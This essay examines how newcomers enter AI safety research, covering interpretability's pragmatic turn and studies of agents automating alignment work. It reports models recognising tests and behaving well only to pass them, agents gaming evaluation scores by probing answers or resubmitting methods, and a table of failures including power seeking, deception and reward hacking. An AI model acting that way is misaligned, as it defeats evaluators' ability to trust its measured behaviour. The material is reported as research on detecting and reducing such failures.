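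Others thought Wentworth had the history backwards. One critic called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and said the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. Some theoretical work assumed that an AI had unlimited computing power, or a strict boundary between its own reasoning and the outside world. This critic and others argued that without regular tests, researchers can't tell whether they are getting closer to a solution or only producing attractive mathematics.

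A defender of theory answered that machine learning researchers make the same simplifying assumptions, and that agent foundations researchers had been the ones trying to do without the boundary. This is a fair defence of using simplified models, but theorists still lack the feedback that experimenters get from measuring their results, though what experimenters measure may be unimportant. A theorist may choose an important question and have no way to tell that the answer is wrong.

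One commenter was sympathetic to the charge of streetlighting but thought Wentworth was rejecting useful work because it was imperfect. The commenter compared him to language and vision researchers who kept dismissing neural networks as shallow pattern matching long after the networks had begun to work. Wentworth replied that he could accept 90 per cent of the work being bad, as it is in most fields, but objected that the most popular work was bad. He proposed testing a result by asking whether it would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem, since solving it might change the systems involved in ways nobody can predict.

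The commenter answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers make them larger. Interpretability could be at a similar stage, when nobody can yet tell an important first step from a dead end. On interpretability, Wentworth largely agreed. He thought most of the research was bad, but that people in the subfield didn't reward bad work too heavily. If humanity had about ten times as long as he expected, he would call the subfield plausibly on track to handle the core problems.

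That concession matters because interpretability is the clearest example of a subfield that gave newcomers well-posed problems. By Wentworth's account, the people who took up those problems may have been working on something important, but too slowly.

Whether streetlighting is a mistake also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. One reader sympathised with the drunk, who at least has a chance of finding his keys if they happen to be in the light. Another argued that if advanced AI is less than about five years away, companies won't have time to adopt a completely new approach, so safety researchers should work with the methods companies already use. Someone who expects it to take several decades has much more reason to spend years on theory.

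### What happened when AI researchers agreed on a measure?

AI research went through a similar change in the 1980s. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, traced the field's history up to 2021. They read archives and old editorials, and interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including officials who had introduced formal testing to the field. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches to AI, and estimated how quickly researchers were publishing on each.

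In the first three decades of AI research, the field's leaders disagreed about what intelligence was and how to reproduce it. Some thought machines should reason by formal logic, others that they should imitate human problem-solving or the brain. Their programs could handle only toy problems, so experiments didn't settle the argument. The American military research agency DARPA gave a few leading researchers large grants with little supervision. In the late 1980s, AI products fell short of their publicity and much of the funding disappeared.

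In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Researchers would write programs to transcribe recordings that the programs hadn't encountered. Whoever transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. DARPA held the first competition in 1987, and a statistical program narrowly beat one that followed rules written by experts. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach, which many linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively.

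This way of comparing programs, now called benchmarking, spread through the field. Koch and Peterson argue that it let AI research absorb talent quickly, because researchers knew what their job was and could tell whether they had succeeded, without first having to agree on a theory of the mind. In the terms used for AI safety, DARPA had replaced a vague question with well-posed problems.

The narrowing came later, after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Until then, researchers had spent about 25 years developing several competing methods, some of them easier to understand or less demanding of data than others. AlexNet closely resembled a neural network from 1989, but training it on graphics chips let its developers increase the number of adjustable parameters from about 10,000 to 60 million. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while research on the other methods stagnated.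 Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. When researchers earn recognition by beating the best score, the safest choice is usually to make a small improvement to the method that holds it.

Benchmarking was only one cause of the field's narrowing. Neural networks gained more than other methods from larger datasets and faster chips, which a few technology companies could afford, and those companies found it less risky to enlarge a working method than to look for a new one. The field stayed varied for a long time before 2012, which suggests that benchmarking doesn't narrow a field by itself. Koch and Peterson credit peer review and formal theory with preserving other goals during those years.

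The history supports part of Wentworth's argument, because it shows that a field can grow quickly by choosing tasks with clear scores, and that careers can then depend on those scores. But Koch and Peterson think it's impossible to say whether such a monoculture produces better or worse knowledge than open-ended research, and they point out that this one brought AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence. It also had serious drawbacks. One is that it produced systems nobody can explain, a problem that much of AI safety research now tries to address.

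The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the streetlight image against theorists. In 2017 two prizewinning researchers complained that machine learning had become "alchemy", because people were building systems without understanding them. LeCun replied that sticking to methods with a good theory, while ignoring others that work better, is like looking for lost car keys under a streetlight. He and Wentworth agree that researchers prefer what they find easy, but LeCun meant mathematics and Wentworth mostly means experiments.

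A shared measure is more dangerous in AI safety than in speech recognition. Someone who buys a speech recogniser wants correct transcripts, so the score measures nearly what the buyer cares about. An alignment researcher wants to know how a future system will behave when people can no longer check it, but has to test a present one. A bad speech recogniser makes obvious mistakes when it hears new voices, whereas a safety method could pass every available test and fail only when an AI became capable enough to deceive its testers. Alignment researchers also may not have decades to return to a neglected idea, as AI researchers did with neural networks, which were out of fashion in the early 2000s.

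Alignment has no single score that everyone tries to raise. Researchers who test unlearning methods use different measures from those who study AI control, and neither group has to beat the other's results to publish. The field may lean towards experiments, but it hasn't yet narrowed to one kind of experiment the way AI research narrowed to neural networks.

### Why did some interpretability researchers change direction?

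At the end of 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that it had spent too long on a well-posed problem of doubtful value. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and turned to more practical tasks. The broadcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said that the subfield had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for it was "probably dead".

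The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They judged each new version by how accurately it reproduced a model's internal activity from only a few features at a time. The scores improved, but the researchers didn't know what a slightly smaller error meant, and a perfect score, which would have been wonderful, seemed unrealistic. After six months they had learned little about whether the method could make a model's activity understandable.

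They learned more by trying to use the features for something. They had predicted that a detector built from a few features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify how much work the field had put into them.

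This is better evidence for the objection than anything in Wentworth's post, because it comes from people who did the work and describes how their measure misled them. But it doesn't fit the story of Bob very well. The team was pursuing one of the most ambitious goals in the field, rather than a modest one chosen because it was easy, and went wrong in how it measured progress.

The researchers now start from a goal that would help with advanced AI, then choose a "proxy task" that they can measure on today's models and that should show progress towards the goal. They ask whether success at the task would persuade them that they were closer to the goal, and if not, they look for another task.

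Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, found a pattern associated with being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. The simple pattern worked at least as well as anything from sparse autoencoders. Subtracting it could itself have caused the misaligned behaviour, though Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely.

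The new approach partly answers the objection, since researchers who follow it have to explain why their measure matters, but their explanation can still be wrong. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only works when a model openly thinks "I should lie now". The detector would get an excellent score but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically.

The approach also gives researchers more reasons to leave a hard problem. Google DeepMind suggests exploring an idea for about two weeks, then dropping it if nobody can find a task that confirms the results. Where today's models allow only very poor tests, it usually recommends waiting for better models. Wentworth's Carol could give the same reasons for leaving a hard problem. But the DeepMind researchers say that someone can spend two weeks on one approach to a hard problem and the next two on another. They ask themselves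 whether they are just giving up and answer "Maybe?", conceding that they have given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making AI safe.

The change makes some of the easiest starting points for newcomers less valuable. The team now expects a stronger justification for projects on toy models and very small language models, because these models' quirks may not appear in the most capable systems. Many problems on Nanda's 2022 list for beginners were about such models. The team also thinks that exploring out of curiosity takes more research taste than working towards a set task, so it often advises people early in their careers to choose a tentative task and change it as they learn. Nanda presented the change to other researchers in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* the day after his team published it.

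### Did the practical turn go too far?

Leo Gao, who works on understanding networks completely, thought the subfield was giving up too soon. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argued that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful explanations of how parts of networks work, and that full understanding would make it much easier to tell what is really going on inside a model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), published later the same month, credits the practical side with testing its ideas against real behaviour, but argues that both positions are missing something.

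The practical approach may also favor the wrong results. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, but must still beat simpler methods that skip this work. This resembles Bob's story, with a practical benchmark in place of his small results.

The most useful exchange about the change was between two commenters, Richard and Rohin. Richard thought that asking researchers to explain the benefits of their work in advance steers them away from major discoveries. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. He distinguished between research that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians, engineering that makes models somewhat safer, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wanted more of the science and feared that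 the next generation would abandon it without knowing what they had given up. He thought interpretability and agent foundations were almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed clearly beneficial.

Rohin answered that most progress comes from small steps. He thought methods such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, even if nobody could prove beforehand that they would. Richard accepted that such engineering might reduce the risk, but said it relied on luck and could also do harm. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether many partial improvements can add up to safety, rather than about whether experimenters choose easy problems. We can't settle that disagreement by surveying what newcomers work on.

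The shift toward practical interpretability was still fairly small. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked on it full-time in 2025, well below its estimate for reverse-engineering.

### What would show that newcomers had gone the wrong way?

To show that tractable problems misdirected newcomers, someone would have to find newcomers who worked on a less important problem because it was easier, and who could have made progress on a more important one. Counting the people who do experiments doesn't show this. Finding that much of their work was useless doesn't show it either, because research on any problem often fails.

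Funders could test this fairly directly by asking newcomers which problem they think matters most before offering them money, then randomly giving some a six-month grant and others a two-year grant with no need to publish. If people with longer grants more often stayed with their first choice and produced results that others could use, short grants would have been drawing people away from good work. If they stayed but produced nothing, Alice was probably right to leave. The test would take several years, and the funder would have to accept that many of the longer grants might produce nothing useful.

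Better records of failed attempts would help too. Several commenters on Wentworth's post wanted researchers to publish accounts of problems they had tried and abandoned. Today a person who spends three months on eliciting latent knowledge and then changes subject may leave no record, so nobody knows how many people like Alice there are or why they left. Published accounts would also save the next newcomer from repeating the same work.

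Wentworth's claim about physicists needs evidence as well. He based it on his own experience and on ILIAD, a conference for theorists where he said many people could see how to approach the hard problems and were making progress. One commenter asked whether anything had come of the meeting half a year later, and whether physicists got further or only spent longer looking at the problem. It would be much more plausible that the field had recruited the wrong people, or given suitable people the wrong work, if a group of physicists worked on these problems for several years and produced results that experimenters also found useful.

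Researchers could also apply Wentworth's test to older experiments. They could check how many of the results that attracted the most newcomers in, say, 2022 still hold for much more capable models or have led to methods that people use. Sparse autoencoders would get a mixed result. But the test favours research that proves useful quickly, so it would be unfair to use it only on experiments or to expect a theory to pass within three years.

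Someone still has to judge which problems are important. One commenter proposed asking forecasters to predict what MIRI will think of a piece of research in five years, and funding the work that does well. That might help a donor who already trusts MIRI, but everyone else would learn only how closely the research matched MIRI's views. A panel with both people like Wentworth and people like Rohin would be more convincing, especially if its members recorded their judgments before they knew which projects had succeeded.

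## Do well-posed problems still give juniors work when AI agents can do them?

A problem that suits a junior without a supervisor also suits an AI agent, meaning a language model that can run programs, search the web and work for hours or days without a person directing each step. Qi and Zhong could study list-sorting networks on their own because they knew how to start and could test their answer. An agent also benefits from knowing how to start, and it needs a test to reveal its mistakes because it has no mentor to notice them.

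In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) listed five properties that determine how soon AI can take over a research task: how easily people can check the result, how well they have specified the task, how quickly feedback arrives, how many examples of such work exist to train on, and how many fields the task combines. Most of Nanda's beginner problems suit AI on all five. One of Africa's examples of work that suits AI is training a sparse autoencoder on a chosen layer with given settings. Africa, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, expected AI to do nearly all such work within six to 12 months of March 2026. He thought his team should stop hiring or funding people mainly to do it.

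### What can agents do with a clear measure of success?

By then, agents were already doing some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces known faults in language models, such as political bias, with little human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced results on a harder task, in which agents had to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's often wrong labels. Researchers use this task as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are.

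In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each attempt on a scale where 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 meant it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and coding questions. But another strong method made no measurable difference when the researchers tried it with Anthropic's production training system. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could learn the correct answer to a test question by changing its answer and seeing whether its score rose.

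Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or in a tool's output |
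| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
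| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. It received a score, posted the result where the other four could build on it, and tried again. Agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and another AI system checked their code.

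Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the shares using their geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.4, whereas their ordinary average is 0.57, and a method that leaves just one benchmark unimproved scores zero. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

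The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a test of the ten failures, while the released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The trial did not test other failures, but it suggests that agents could take over some of the work of the hundreds of people who adjust models' behaviour at AI companies.

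The agents' success depended on how well people had stated the problem. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, its winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2 per cent of the gap or made the model worse. Someone still had to choose several good measures before the agents could produce useful work. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

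### Did the agents beat human researchers?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 paid researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and all had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which Chen and colleagues then carried out and scored as they had the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

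Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it, whereas the agents learned from every score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it is probably partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues add that the strongest alignment researchers might have done better, especially with the time and resources of a leading AI company. The scoring rule also put single attempts at a disadvantage, because neglecting one benchmark reduces the total to zero and the researchers couldn't see that result and try to fix it.

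The difference in cost matters to an employer even if the contest was unfair. At $150 an hour, eight hours of work on an idea cost up to $1,200. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost $960, not counting the chips for training. So an employer with a problem like this can get about 150 tested methods for roughly the price of one untested idea.

The agents didn't seem to need an experienced researcher's guidance either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read the same published research, so even those that chose their own direction drew on human ideas. Wen and colleagues found that agents improved faster when each began with a different broad direction, so some kinds of guidance may help on some problems.

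### What happened when the question was open-ended?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions that had no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the structure of language models' personas and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its usual inputs. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

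The agents could do the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets to test their hypotheses, and dropped the ambitious ones when early results were poor. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer built into the experiment never accepted a draft, and the agents added caveats rather than starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

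A supervisor could have caught most of these mistakes in a short meeting. The ARC researcher who mentored olympiad medallists worried about juniors who give up on a bad project too late. The agents gave up on their best ideas too early and then stayed with poor ones, so they also needed help deciding when to give up.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. One grader, Africa, had argued in March that AI couldn't yet replace researchers' judgment. Some of the core team were also known to doubt that AI would soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running on different software, made many of the same mistakes on the question about tables. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. They didn't give the questions to human juniors, who might also have failed if given six days.

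Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the contrast probably has more to do with the tasks than with the model, although the software around it also differed. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew how to start, which is half of what makes a problem well-posed, but they had no reliable way to tell whether one attempt was better than the last. Chen and colleagues' agents got a number after each attempt, and could succeed even if 149 ideas failed, as long as one worked.

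### Which research is hardest to evaluate?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI can more easily take over research that people can evaluate. Developers can train an AI on any signal that separates good work from bad, or use that signal to improve how the AI works without training it. Research that aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score, is the easiest for AI to take over.

Carlsmith thinks much empirical alignment research is harder to judge than that but resembles ordinary science. Judging it means asking whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits other results, but further experiments can settle many disagreements. He is fairly optimistic about automating this research because people have a good record of evaluating similar work in other sciences. Conceptual research has no experiments or proofs to settle disputes, so people have to think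 and argue about the question, and they often still disagree.

Kirgis and colleagues used questions from ordinary science. Experts had no trouble rejecting both papers, and AI reviewers found many of the same faults. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, companies could train agents to satisfy them, and juniors might soon face competition on open-ended experiments too. But Kirgis and colleagues can't yet tell whether the reviewers are that good, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

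Conceptual alignment research may stay with people for longer. Carlsmith's examples of such research include clarifying what agency is and finding flaws in plans that nobody can test yet, which covers much of agent foundations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on hard-to-check questions could look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. But Carlsmith isn't sure conceptual work will be harder to automate in practice. He finds leading AI systems better at philosophy than most clever undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments.

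Even if people keep the conceptual work, most juniors will have trouble joining in, and agents are taking over the kind of experiments that had given juniors work. The remaining work includes turning a vague worry into a precise question. Flynn called this disentanglement and couldn't explain how to do it. Africa thinks most of his team's research is stuck at this point. Three of five agendas explicitly stated that the right precise questions hadn't been found. He expected AI to help by suggesting possible versions of a question, but not, for at least the next 18 months, to replace the person who decides which version captures the original worry.

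### What do employers expect?

The employers and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. Most of the technical organisations thought connectors, who create new research agendas, would become more valuable within two years. Few employers wanted connectors in 2024, so this would be a large change.

They also found that AI tools helped senior engineers much more than juniors. An experienced engineer notices when an AI has designed a program badly and tells it what to change. A junior often accepts the program, and someone has to rewrite it later. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and they were moving towards agents that build whole features by themselves.

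These forecasts can't be checked before late 2027. Records of how many juniors the same organisations hired each year, and for what work, would be a good test. The number of training places is a poor measure, because a programme can keep growing after employers have lost interest in its graduates. A fall in junior hiring wouldn't by itself show that AI agents were the cause, because the employers MATS interviewed were already turning juniors away for lack of supervisors.

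Wen and colleagues see automation as a benefit. They say that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers, and that working on well-specified problems takes time away from vaguer ones that need human judgment. This makes sense for experienced researchers who have vague problems they want to work on, but juniors who can't yet make progress on such problems gain much less when agents take over the well-specified ones.

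### Could juniors work with agents instead?

With agents, a junior could attempt a larger problem than Qi and Zhong did. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues handled engineering that a beginner might need months to learn. A person working with them could insist on better data or return to an idea that an agent had dropped too soon. Agents also record every failed attempt, and Wen and colleagues suggest that a searchable record would save the next researcher from repeating those failures. A junior who sees the results of 30 small experiments a month instead of three experiments might also develop research taste sooner, though none of these studies tested that.

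It is less clear that such a junior would need less supervision. The AI reviewers raised many of the faults the experts considered most damaging, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. A junior might do the same. Agents could answer technical questions and so cut the mentor time each junior needs, as better problem statements did in the earlier model. Or the mentor might need as long as before, because the junior would bring ten times as many results and not know which to trust.

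If employers give small problems to agents, juniors can still solve them for practice, as physics students solve textbook problems with known answers. But the field wouldn't employ these juniors, because nobody would need their results or have much reason to pay for them. Training would become a cost with no immediate return. An organisation that replaced its juniors with agents would save money now but have fewer people to promote into mentoring later, and it might hope other organisations would do the training.

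Juniors could replace some of the work they lose to agents by testing the benchmarks those agents use. Chen and colleagues imagine people choosing or building benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining the best ones. A junior could look for a way to make a model score well on a sycophancy benchmark while it still flatters its users. This task is well-posed because anyone can check whether the trick works. It would also be useful, since Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

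Designing a new benchmark is harder for a beginner, who has to decide what counts as the bad behaviour and anticipate how an agent might cheat. Chen and colleagues also propose a system that would automatically turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. If it worked, agents would do part of the design work too.
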